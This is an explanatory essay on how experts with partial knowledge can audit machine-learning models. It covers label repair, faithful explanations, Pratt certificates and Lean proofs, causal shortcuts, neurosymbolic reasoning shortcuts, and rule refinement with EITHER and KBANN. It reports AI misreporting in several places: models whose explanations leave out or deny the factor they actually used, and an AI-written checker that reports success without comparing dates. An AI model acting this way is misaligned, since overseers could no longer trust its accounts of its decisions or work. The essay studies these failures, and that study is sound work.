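Yu and Luo tested their program by damaging 1,080 of 3,599 CLadder examples. It made 514 repairs, 6 of them wrong. A language model acting as the judge repaired 714 examples, but it also changed 77 correct answers to wrong ones, all on questions it had answered wrongly itself.

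The cautious method left 228 damaged examples in place and discarded 154 good ones. A looser version, with one translation and no further checks, made 772 repairs, 63 of them wrong, and models trained on its output were about as accurate as those trained on the cautious method's output. On another dataset, where the translations were nearly always right, the cautious method withheld 206 correct repairs and lowered the trained models' accuracy by 2.5 points.

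The official can copy only part of this method. Yu and Luo have the full rules of causal inference, so their main uncertainty is whether the program has understood the question. If the official's rules lack a condition, three identical readings of a claim will all lead to the same wrong award. She also can't discard a claim because her rules don't settle it.

### Prose that does not describe the decision

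Suppose the model awards Mrs Reed's neighbour the benefit because of the neighbour's postcode, then writes a letter that correctly goes through all six conditions. Every claim in the letter is true and relevant, but the letter is unfaithful because it leaves out the model's actual reason. A check that looks only at the text can't detect this.

Havaldar and colleagues overlook this problem when they interpret their results. They found little or no relation between expert alignment and accuracy in most cases, and concluded that the best models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. But they measured only what the models wrote. A model might use the same criteria as a doctor and describe them badly, or give a doctor's criteria in its explanation while using others to reach its answer.

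The official can test the letter by resubmitting the claim with only the postcode changed. If the decision changes and neither letter mentions the postcode, at least one of them has left out a factor that affected the decision. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, cite a study that found failures of this kind in real models, which denied relying on information they had demonstrably used.

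One might hope to avoid the problem by looking inside the model. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small language models to write an explanation followed by a claim that a program could verify. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the program's verdict from the model's internal state while it processed the explanation. The training minimised

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}} L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{cons}} L_{\text{cons}}$$

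where $L_{\text{LM}}$ measures errors in predicting the next word, $L_{\text{claim}}$ measures errors in the claim, and $L_{\text{cons}}$ measures errors by the classifier. The last term pushes the model to keep the information behind the claim in its internal representation of the explanation.

In an experiment with artificial data, a model trained without that term made the right claim every time, but the classifier could predict the verdict from the explanation only 5% of the time. The model had evidently based its claim on something other than the explanation. With the term, the classifier was right every time in the best versions. In a related test, the researchers replaced the internal state for one explanation with the state for another. The claim changed to match in 73% to 89% of cases for models trained with the term, compared with 31% without it, so the explanation influenced the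 claim when the term was used.

However, the prose could still be useless. When the models explained computer code, the classifier was 98.6% accurate and the models' structured claims were correct, but the explanations fluently described unrelated algorithms. An auditor who looked only at the internal state would have thought the explanations were fine.

Ananthula and Kumarappan found the same failure in GPT-2, which had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text, and concluded that a lack of capacity was not the cause. The result is weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards. But it shows that a model can contain the right information without including it in its explanation.

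### Proofs that need no trust in the model

Faithfulness matters less if the written argument is enough to establish the answer. A reader can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician thought of it. Bowers and Ludäscher propose that AI systems supply such evidence wherever possible, and they illustrate this by asking Claude whether 474,397,531 is prime.

The model first wrote a short program that tried every possible divisor. When the user asked for better evidence, it produced a *Pratt certificate*, which proves that a number $N$ is prime by means of another number $a$. The certificate lists the prime factors of $N - 1$, which in this case is $2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 251^3$, and gives $a = 46{,}305{,}020$. The reader then has to check that

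$$a^{N-1} \equiv 1 \pmod N \qquad\text{and}\qquad a^{(N-1)/p} \not\equiv 1 \pmod N \ \text{ for each prime factor } p \text{ of } N-1$$

where $\equiv$ means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by $N$.

The case $N = 7$ and $a = 3$ shows why this works. When divided by 7, the powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which are all the numbers from 1 to 6, and then the sequence repeats. If 7 had a smaller factor other than 1, that factor would be missing from the list, because once a power of 3 shares a factor with 7, no later power can leave remainder 1. Nothing is missing, so 7 has no such factor. The two conditions guarantee that the list for $N$ is also complete, so nobody has to write it out. Finding a certificate can take a lot of computation, but checking it is quick.

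Finally, the model wrote a proof for Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. For instance, Lean rejects a proof of $a + b = b + a$ that relies on the fact that $a \times b = b \times a$. Using that fact here is one of the errors that Ananthula and Kumarappan planted in their data. The person running Lean does not have to understand the proof or know whether the number is prime.

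An official who uses Lean to check a proof still has to confirm that the formal statement means what she intended. This is easy for a statement about prime numbers but hard for a legal rule. Suppose she writes down the conditions for a hospital benefit in Lean but leaves out the requirement to have paid contributions. Lean could then verify a valid proof that a claimant qualifies, even though he has never paid any.

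For many legal questions, nobody can write down such a rule. Bowers and Ludäscher's other example is a US Supreme Court case about whether someone can sue a hotel over its website if she never planned to stay there. The model turned 164 pages of legal briefs into a map of 40 arguments, with 52 links where one argument attacks another and 40 where one supports another. A program can check that every link connects two arguments on the map, but a lawyer has to judge whether one argument really undermines another.

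The model also wrote the program that checked the map, and Bowers and Ludäscher report that it confirmed there were no "impossible argument orderings". In the code they print, however, that part of the program never compares dates and reports success for every attack, whatever the order. It also lists the brief from disability rights organisations before the respondent's, although the organisations filed theirs a week later. Anyone who knew the filing dates could have noticed this ordering mistake by reading the code, without knowing any law.

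## Estimating how much knowledge is enough

Two filing dates were enough to expose the mistake in that program, but an official who knows five of the six conditions for the hospital benefit can still approve a model that ignores the sixth. An expert knows enough if their knowledge rules out the mistakes the model might be making. More data can sometimes rule these out without an expert, but some mistakes fit the data perfectly no matter how much there is.

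### Why pooled data cannot separate causes from shortcuts

Suppose two clinics pool their records to predict an illness that half their patients have. Poor sleep matches the illness in 75% of the records, meaning the patient either is ill and sleeps badly or is well and sleeps well. Lack of exercise matches it in 85%. Either could be a cause or a result of the illness.

The numbers come from *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which shows that two different causal processes produce exactly these records. Either poor sleep causes the illness, which then makes people exercise less, or lack of exercise causes the illness, which then disturbs sleep. The table shows how often each feature matches the illness.

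| Records | Sleep is the cause: sleep | Sleep is the cause: exercise | Exercise is the cause: sleep | Exercise is the cause: exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 75% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Clinic B | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Both, pooled | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

The combinations agree too. Under both stories, for example, both features match the illness in 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, of the pooled records. A million more records would not help. But if each record says which clinic it came from, the answer is easy to see, because the cause matches the illness equally often at both clinics and the other feature does not. (This assumes that causes work the same way everywhere.)

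Lin and colleagues prove that any pooled data could also have been produced by some other process in which at least one of the shortcuts is a cause. A method that seems to find the causes from pooled data alone must therefore rely on an assumption, which may be false.

They demonstrated this with two datasets of coloured digits. In one, the label depended on the digit's shape and colour was a shortcut. In the other, the roles were reversed. The shortcut matched the label in only 10% of the test images. These are the test accuracies, in percent.

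| Method | Knows the source of each training image? | Shape is the cause | Colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF, which concentrates on cases a simple model gets wrong | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL, which guesses the sources from a first model's errors | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, which looks for a predictor that is best in every source | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

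Anyone who tested EIIL only on the first dataset would have thought it had solved the problem.

Exact sources are not always necessary, because Lin and colleagues' method infers them from side information, such as the date or place of each record. The side information must add no information about the label beyond what the real causes provide. For each shortcut, there must also be a way to use the side information to divide the data into groups between which the shortcut's relation to the label changes.

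In one experiment, models learned to tell from photographs whether celebrities were smiling, using training data in which smiling was correlated with gender. The researchers withheld the gender annotation but supplied others, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one annotation, accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM, which used the gender annotation. However, one of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which may violate the first condition because smiling raises the cheeks.

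An expert can also settle the matter without looking at any records. For example, a doctor who knows that the illness makes people exercise less can rule out the second story. Resubmitting altered cases can't replace this knowledge, because it shows only which feature the model uses, not which one it should use.

### How many examples an expert's statement saves

Once an expert has ruled something out, the model may need fewer examples to learn the rest. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out how many fewer. They treat the expert's statement as a constraint on the model's explanations, such as "the slope for hair colour must be zero", and consider only models that come close to satisfying it. If $H'$ is the set of those models, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model's error rate is at most

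$$\text{err}^* + 2R_n(H') + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled cases, and $\text{err}^*$ is the lowest error rate of any model that satisfies the constraint by a small margin. $R_n(H')$ measures the set's flexibility by how well its models can fit random labels on $n$ cases. The last term allows for an unlucky sample.

A constraint makes $H'$ smaller, which lowers the middle term. The saving can be large for a linear model, which adds up weighted features. Suppose the experts know the right direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another, to within an angle $\tau$. For $d$ features whose values are spread evenly over a sphere, Pukdee and colleagues prove that

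$$R_n(H') \le \frac{B}{\sqrt n}\left(p\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}\right), \qquad p = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights and erf is the standard error function. Without the constraint, the bound is $B/\sqrt n$. With 100 features and an angle of 30°, the expression in brackets is about a half, so a quarter of the labelled cases is enough to make the middle term equally small. At 10° it is about a fifth, and 4% of the cases will do. But few experts could state the relative importance of 100 features to within 10°.

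Rough knowledge gives weaker guarantees for neural networks. Consider a small network with $m$ internal units and a total output weight of at most $B$, whose slopes must be within $\tau$ of the known ones. The new bound is tighter than the standard one only if $\tau < 2B/(3m)$, which is two thirds of the largest possible average weight per unit. For a fixed $B$, experts must therefore know the slopes more precisely as the number of units grows.

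In practice, rough knowledge can help more than the bound suggests. Pukdee and colleagues trained classifiers on texts from YouTube and Yelp, using constraints derived from a single crude rule that an expert could write in a minute, such as "delicious" indicating a positive review. They applied the constraints to 150 unlabelled texts. In most settings their method beat ordinary training, a slope penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, and a method that learned from the same texts without constraints.

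A false constraint raises $\text{err}^*$, and more data will not lower it. If the official declares contributions irrelevant and the model excludes them, even the best such model will get 8.3% of single-failure claims wrong.

Explained cases also provide more assurance when used to test a model than when used to train it. Under Pukdee and colleagues' bound, at 95% confidence, a model that satisfies a constraint on all 300 of its explained training cases could still break it on 9% of new cases, or more if the model is flexible. The official who tested a finished model on 300 altered claims could put that figure below 1%. The bound is loose, but that explains only part of the difference, because training can fit the model to those 300 cases.

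A network can also need fewer examples and still reach its answers for the wrong reasons. Rijsbosch removed every irrelevant fact, which is the most that any statement about irrelevance could achieve, and his networks still misjudged many single-failure claims.

### When the model obeys the rule but mixes up its concepts

Experts may know the whole rule and be able to build it into the model. In a *neurosymbolic* model, neural detectors read concepts from the raw input, and a fixed rule determines the label from those concepts. The training data usually include the labels but not the concepts, so the detectors have to learn each concept without labelled examples of it.

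Suppose such a model reads scanned claim forms, with one detector for marriage to the patient and another for presence in the UK. The rule requires both, so each detector could detect the other's condition without changing any decision. An unmarried woman in Leeds will correctly be refused, but the explanation will be that she is abroad. If the government later extends the benefit to people abroad, the model will approve unmarried claimants in the UK and refuse married ones overseas.

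Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a *reasoning shortcut*. In their example, a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If it mistakes pedestrians for red lights, it still stops every time, but an ambulance that uses the same detectors and is allowed to ignore red lights could fail to stop for pedestrians.

The smallest example has two bits, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and a label that is their exclusive-or, meaning that it is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Each bit has its own detector. A detector can read its bit correctly, flip it, always answer 0 or always answer 1, so there are 16 possible pairs of detectors. A detector that always gives the same answer fails, because the label depends on both bits. That leaves four pairs, three of which appear in the table. (Flipping only the second bit fails in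 the same way as flipping only the first.)

| True bits | Right label | Both read correctly | Both flipped | Only the first flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 1 → 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |

Both the correct pair of detectors and the pair that flips both bits fit every label. The training data already include every possible case, so collecting more would not show which pair is correct, but a single labelled bit would. If an expert says that the first bit in some case is 1, the first detector cannot be the one that flips it, so the second detector must also be correct.

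The model's design affects how many labelled bits it needs. If one network reads both bits together, it can treat each of the four inputs separately. Each input has two readings that give the right label, so $2^4 = 16$ ways of reading the bits fit the data, and the expert has to label one bit in each of the four inputs. Changing the label also helps. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the subject, points out that if the label is the *sum* of the two bits, only the correct pair of detectors fits.

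In general, let $g$ be the true concepts in a case, $\alpha$ a way of reading them, and $\beta$ the rule. Marconato and colleagues show that the number of ways that fit the data perfectly is

$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}$$

All but one of these are shortcuts. For the hospital benefit, the six conditions can be true or false in 64 combinations, 63 of which lead to a refusal. If a single network processes the whole form, it can interpret each of those 63 as any of the 63, which gives $63^{63}$, or about $10^{113}$, ways to decide every claim correctly.

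With a separate detector for each of the six conditions, seven claims are enough in principle. One valid claim shows that every detector must output yes when its condition is met. A claim that fails only on age must be refused, so the age detector must output no. Without that claim, the age detector could output yes for everybody. Five more single-failure claims settle the other detectors in the same way. Real detectors need far more than seven examples because they also have to learn to extract information from the forms.

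The experiments of Marconato and colleagues show that these shortcuts are not just a theoretical possibility. Using the exclusive-or of three bits and all possible cases, they trained 30 nearly perfect models of each of three types, and every one had learned a shortcut. When the design forced the models to read each bit separately, none did. (If the three bits share one detector, flipping them all reverses the label, so the tie in the two-bit example disappears.)

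Reading each digit separately was not enough when cases were missing. In another experiment, three models added two handwritten digits but were shown only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Without help, they scored between 85 and 99 on the sums. The table shows how well they recognised the individual digits, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Help during training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
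|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for some digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| A penalty for neglecting some of the digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

Labels that might settle the question in theory may not settle it in practice, because training does not always find the solution that fits them.

A second rule about the same concepts can work better. In a similar task, models trained on sums alone recognised almost no digits. Those trained on products alone scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored at least 98. For the benefit model, the official could add decisions about another payment that requires marriage but not presence in the UK, so that the two detectors could no longer swap.

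Experts can look for possible swaps between concepts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules and describes an addition task in which the concepts 1 and 2 can be swapped. But finding no swaps is not enough, as Marconato and colleagues note in the overview. For example, three values might still rotate even if no two can be swapped.

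Even when the rule allows no mix-up, learning the concepts from labels can take a lot of data. The overview reports a result by Wang and colleagues that, for $k$ concepts sharing a detector, the number of examples needed to guarantee a concept error below $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^k$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many examples with two concepts, and about 64 times as many with six.

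### Sparse, incomplete and wrong feedback

A small amount of feedback can improve explanations considerably if it is correct. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) used boxes drawn around objects to train image classifiers to rely on the object rather than the background. With boxes on only 25 images, or 1% of the training data, a score for how much of the explanation fell inside the box rose by up to 23 percentage points. This shows that the explanations improved, but it is weaker evidence that the models did.

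One of the training methods in that work also performed well with boxes that were much too large. An oversized box gives incomplete but correct feedback, because everything outside it is background. A box that is too small would be worse, because it would train the model to ignore part of the object.

Incomplete feedback does more damage when it leaves part of a shortcut available. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) tests this on the digits and grey patches described earlier by marking only the lower half of each patch as irrelevant. The upper half has the same shade and predicts the digit just as well, so a model could follow the feedback completely and still use the shortcut. The test also includes arbitrary feedback, which marks regions unrelated to either the digit or the patch. This should do little harm if the method penalises the use of marked regions,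 but if it rewards their use, as one of the methods does, it encourages the model to rely on something irrelevant.

Some methods are designed for imperfect annotations. According to *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), the RES framework assumes that people draw inexact boundaries, leave out regions, and mark areas as simply relevant or irrelevant, while the model's explanation assigns degrees of relevance. RES outperformed two earlier methods in benchmark tests and withstood these kinds of noise. *DUE* (2024) mentions another method, MAGI, which is designed to learn from several noisy and incomplete annotations. Both methods can handle careless marking by people who know what matters, but neither can supply a region that every annotator mistakenly believes is irrelevant.

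Consistently wrong feedback is harder to overcome. Marconato and colleagues trained a model to choose driving actions from real road scenes described by 21 concepts. Labelling the concepts raised its concept score from 39 to 61, while its action score fell from 71 to 68. The exception was turning left. The annotators had marked the necessary concepts as absent in many scenes where a left turn was possible, and the model learned to do the same.

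This differs from the random errors that Steging and colleagues introduced into their court cases, where retraining still helped even when a quarter of the facts were wrong. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of cases, but if the annotators repeat the same mistake every time, the model can't distinguish it from a real rule.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the expert has tested a model against everything she knows and found nothing wrong. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how likely the model is to be faulty anyway.

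Let $p$ be the chance of a fault before testing. Let $c$ be her *coverage*, the chance that a fault, if there is one, is of a kind her knowledge could reveal, and let $d$ be the chance that her tests detect such a fault. Assume that she never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,(1-cd)}{p\,(1-cd) + (1-p)}$$

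Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being faulty ($p$), the available knowledge covers 50% of faults ($c$), and the check detects 90% of the faults covered ($d$). A faulty model then passes with probability $1 - 0.45 = 0.55$, and the probability that a model that passes is faulty is $0.165 / 0.865$, or 19%. With full coverage, that probability falls to $0.03 / 0.73$, or 4%.

| Coverage | Chance of a fault after a clean result, 90% detection | The same, 60% detection |
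|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 19% | 23% |
| 75% | 12% | 19% |
| 100% | 4% | 15% |

An expert who covers half the faults gains little from testing more thoroughly, because even perfect detection would only lower the chance of a fault from 19% to 18%. She would do better to ask a colleague what she has missed. With 90% detection, she needs to cover about 82% of the faults to get that chance below 10%, and about 97% to get it below 5%.

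An official's coverage can differ from the share of conditions she knows. If she knows about marriage, presence in the UK and capital, she knows half of the six conditions. But Bench-Capon's networks had most trouble with age and distance, and she could not have found those faults. Simple conditions may be the easiest for both people and networks to learn. If so, the faults will tend to be in the conditions that experts know least about.

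It is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. The official can measure detection by planting faults in a model and counting how many she finds, but she can only plant faults she has thought of. A rough alternative is a method from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. Suppose two officials separately list the conditions they know. One lists four, the other lists three, and two conditions are on both lists. The estimated total is $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$, so between them they know five out of about six. The true total is probably higher, because people tend to know the same obvious conditions, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

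The formula also assumes that a model has at most one fault. A model with several unrelated faults is more likely to fail at least one test, which lowers the share of passing models that are faulty. False alarms raise that share because fewer good models pass. If the expert wrongly objects to a fifth of good models, the share rises from 19% to 23%.

### The least that each method requires

The table gives the minimum an expert must know to use each method, and what she still cannot determine or repair with only that knowledge.

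| Method | Least knowledge required | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an irrelevant feature and resubmitting the case | One irrelevant feature | Whether the model uses the relevant features correctly |
| Breaking a condition in an approved case | One necessary condition | All the other conditions |
| Building a rationale test set | Every condition that could affect the cases in it | How the model treats cases unlike those in the set |
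| Comparing attributions with expert knowledge | A list of relevant features | How the model combines them |
| Shortening an explanation with a background constraint | One true fact about which cases can occur | How the model treats the cases the constraint excludes |
| Calculating scores that respect causes | One feature that comes before another in the causal order | Whether the model itself uses the earlier feature |
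| Attaching reasons to a case | Enough reasons to justify one decision | Conditions that cause no mistakes in the training data |
| Penalising reliance on a feature | One irrelevant feature | Related features that carry the same information |
| Adding altered copies of a case | One irrelevant feature and other realistic values for it | Changes unlike those in the copies |
| Removing a concept inside the model | Enough to recognise an irrelevant concept | Concepts that the tool does not capture |
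| Checking written reasoning | One rule that bears on a claim in the text | Whether the text describes how the model decided |
| Separating causes from shortcuts in pooled data | The source of each record, or suitable side information | Shortcuts that behave the same way in every source |
| Building a rule into the model | The full rule, and often some labelled concepts or a second rule | Whether the rule itself is right |

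## Deciding who is wrong when the model and the experts disagree

All the methods so far assume that what the expert states is correct, but sometimes the model is right and the expert is wrong. For example, the dermatologists who audited the melanoma programs could not say whether the programs' reliance on brown spots was a mistake.

Suppose the benefit model refuses a claim, and the explanation is that the claimant paid contributions in only two of the last five years. If this surprises the official, there are four ways to read the conflict:

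- **The model is wrong.** It relies on contributions, which do not matter.
- **The explanation misreports the model.** The model refused the claim for some other reason.
- **The official's knowledge is wrong.** She believes that the government abolished the contributions rule, but it is still in force.
- **Her knowledge is silent.** She has never heard of such a rule, and the model has learned a real one from past decisions.

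She can rule out one of the last two possibilities by checking whether her notes contradict the explanation or just don't cover it. She needs evidence to decide among the remaining possibilities.

| Reading | Changing only the feature and running the model again | Data from another site | A fresh experiment, or the text of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | The output changes. | The feature usually stops predicting the right answer. | The feature does not matter. |
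| The explanation misreports the model | The output stays the same. | Tells her nothing about the explanation. | Tells her nothing about the explanation. |
| The knowledge is wrong | The output changes. | The feature still predicts the right answer. | The feature matters, although the experts denied it. |
| The knowledge is silent | The output changes. | The feature still predicts the right answer. | The feature matters, and the experts had no view. |

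Changing the feature is usually the easiest test, so it should come first. As in the earlier tests, the official should alter approved claims, because the refused claim may have other faults. If the model does use contributions, she can check the statute to see whether it should, but a doctor with the same kind of question may need a new study.

When nobody can change a feature in isolation, the fallback is to compare the explanation with one from a second method. If the two explanations conflict about whether the model uses the feature, at least one is misleading. Agreement proves less, because methods that make the same simplifying assumptions can make the same mistakes.

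With images, researchers can hide a region and see whether the model still works. *Mask of Truth* reports that this gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in retinal photographs used to detect glaucoma. It warns that a model may look at the right region and still use the wrong feature there. *RoentMod* (2026) describes an image generator that adds one disease to a normal chest X-ray so researchers can check whether predictions for other diseases change. If adding fluid to the lungs raises the score for pneumonia, the model may be confusing the two, or the generator may have added more than fluid.

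Testing a model on data from another site exposes only the shortcuts that are specific to the original site. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) notes that pneumonia detectors performed substantially differently between hospital systems. But *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists the use of chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung among known shortcuts. Doctors in other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that relies on them could do well there while missing the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

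### Using data to correct the experts' rules

In the 1990s, researchers on *theory refinement* assumed that the experts' rules were roughly right and used classified examples to correct them. EITHER, one of the best-known programs, dates back to *Changing the Rules* (Ourston and Mooney, 1990). It edits the rules directly and tries to change as little as possible.

As Mooney and Ourston (1994) explain in *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement*, rules can be too strict because one is missing or has a condition too many. They can be too lenient because one should not exist or lacks a condition. EITHER looks for examples that the rules get wrong and tries deletions first:

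1. If the rules reject an example they should accept, EITHER deletes the conditions that stand in the way.
2. If they accept an example they should reject, it deletes the rules responsible.
3. If a deletion would cause new mistakes, it instead learns a new rule or an extra condition from the examples.

In Mooney and Ourston's example, a cup is a stable, liftable object that is open at the top. To be liftable, it must be light and easy to grasp. It is easy to grasp if it has a handle, or is small and made of styrofoam, or is small and ceramic. If the expert forgets the rule about handles, the remaining rules reject two of the three cups in the training data. EITHER could accept both by deleting "small" from the ceramic rule, or by deleting both "small" and "styrofoam" from the styrofoam rule. It prefers the single deletion, but checks whether this would make the rules accept anything that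 is not a cup. Mooney and Ourston report that EITHER can recover the missing rule from six examples.

If the examples contain no errors, EITHER is guaranteed to produce rules that classify all of them correctly. But the smallest change that fits the examples may still be wrong for new cases. If past officials mistakenly paid claimants who had £3,500 in capital, EITHER would loosen a correct capital limit to fit those decisions.

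However, EITHER changes a rule only if an example contradicts it, so it keeps conditions that cause no mistakes in the data, such as the later pension age for men. The expert who explained only a program's mistakes never got to mention that condition.

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a different approach called KBANN, which turns the rules into a neural network and then retrains it. Each conclusion becomes a unit whose output is

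$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sum_j w_j a_j - \theta)}}$$

where $a_j$ is the output of an earlier unit or an input fact, $w_j$ is the strength of its connection, and $\theta$ is the threshold. For a rule that requires $P$ conditions to be true, and possibly others to be false, KBANN sets

$$w_j = +4 \text{ (must be true)}, \qquad w_j = -4 \text{ (must be false)}, \qquad \theta = 4\left(P - \tfrac12\right)$$

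Under a simplified rule, a claimant qualifies if she is married to the patient, has paid contributions and is not abroad. Here $P = 2$ and $\theta = 6$. If she meets all three conditions, the sum is 8 and the output is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. If she fails any one of them, the sum is at most 4 and the output is at most 0.12. Before training, the network therefore makes the same decisions as the rule.

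KBANN then adds connections with strengths near zero, including some from features that are not in the rules but that an expert thinks may be relevant. Training can strengthen these connections if the examples support them, and weaken the ones that came from the rules. However, the network's initial answers are confident, and standard training changes confident answers very little, even when they are wrong. Towell and Shavlik therefore used a different measure of error that produces large corrections for confident mistakes.

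They also describe an optional penalty for departing from the experts' rules:

$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{(w_i - w_i^{\text{init}})^2}{1 + (w_i - w_i^{\text{init}})^2}$$

where $w_i^{\text{init}}$ is a connection's original strength. A larger $\lambda$ gives the experts more weight against the data. No single connection can add more than $\lambda$ to the penalty, so a few large revisions can cost less than many moderate ones. They did not use this penalty in the experiments they report.

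### Rules that found no promoters

Both programs were tried on *promoters*, short stretches of DNA just before genes, where a protein called RNA polymerase binds. Biologists can detect promoters in the laboratory, so they can identify them without relying on the rules. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The rules came from the biological literature.

The rules classified half of the sequences correctly, but only because they rejected every sequence, including all the promoters. To count as a promoter, a sequence had to match the rules exactly in at least 11 positions, and every real promoter had at least one mismatch. The rules were too strict but still useful, since some looser versions, which require enough of the conditions to hold rather than all of them, classify 97% of the sequences correctly.

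Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on each of 106 sequences after training it on the other 105. On promoters and a second DNA task, it did better in almost every comparison than six programs that learned from examples alone. Its advantage over an ordinary neural network was greatest when there were few examples. EITHER also did better than a program without rules, but Towell and Shavlik report that KBANN did better still. A likely reason is that a network can accept a partial match by adjusting its weights, while EITHER has to keep or delete each condition.

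KBANN's corrections are harder to read than EITHER's. Towell and Shavlik addressed this in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* by extracting rules from the trained network. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the network, and more accurate than those from a program that refined rules directly. A biologist can compare the extracted rules with the originals and test the differences in the laboratory.

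### Repairing a faulty planning description

A newer method uses a language model to make the corrections. *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement* (Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to planning, where a program needs to know what each action requires and changes. Vasileiou and colleagues took written descriptions of six domains and removed, added or reversed 40%, 60% or 80% of these requirements and effects. GPT-5.2 then turned each damaged description into formal rules.

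A logic solver then tested the rules on ten tasks that should be possible and ten that should not. When a task failed, the solver found a minimal set of rules that together caused the failure. In one example, the rules said that picking up a block removes it from the table, but that a block must be on the table before anyone can stack it on another, so no block could be stacked. GPT-5.2 received both rules and a message that at least one was wrong, then tried again.

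The final rules passed all 20 tasks in 15 of the 18 settings. When the feedback to GPT-5.2 identified only the failed task, the rules passed all 20 in three settings. In 12 others, they could not solve any of the possible tasks. Like the promoter rules, these rules were right about half of the time because they allowed almost nothing.

All three failures with the full method came from a domain called Mystery. It has the same structure as a standard block-stacking problem, which the method solved every time, but uses odd names such as "harmony" and "feast". Vasileiou and colleagues suspect that the names prevented GPT-5.2 from using what it knew about blocks. If so, some of the successful repairs may have depended on the model's prior knowledge as well as on the solver's explanations. The method did succeed on two new domains, but both were simple. One was about an ant on a grid, and the other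 was about opening and locking windows.

The method also requires someone to know which tasks are possible. An expert can often judge this even if she cannot state the underlying rules. The experiments did not test what happens if she misjudges some tasks.

In *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025) leave the corrections to people. Their program might show an engineer that it refused a loan because the applicant's debt payments were 40% of her income, above the limit of 35%, and compare her with an approved applicant whose payments were 20%. The engineer then decides whether the limit is too strict. They demonstrate this on one loan example, which doesn't show whether engineers end up with better rules.

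### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

In theory refinement, the experts at least have rules to correct. But a model may also use concepts that the experts have no words for. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, is a good place to look for such concepts because it plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human concepts inside it. However, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the deeper layers of another strong chess network matched human concepts less well than its early layers.

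Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's internal state. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction with few nonzero entries such that

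$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every move $t$. Here $z_t^{+}$ is the internal state in the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the state in a rejected one. They reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

They then applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after training on examples of it. It also had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce $v$ more accurately than patterns from human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

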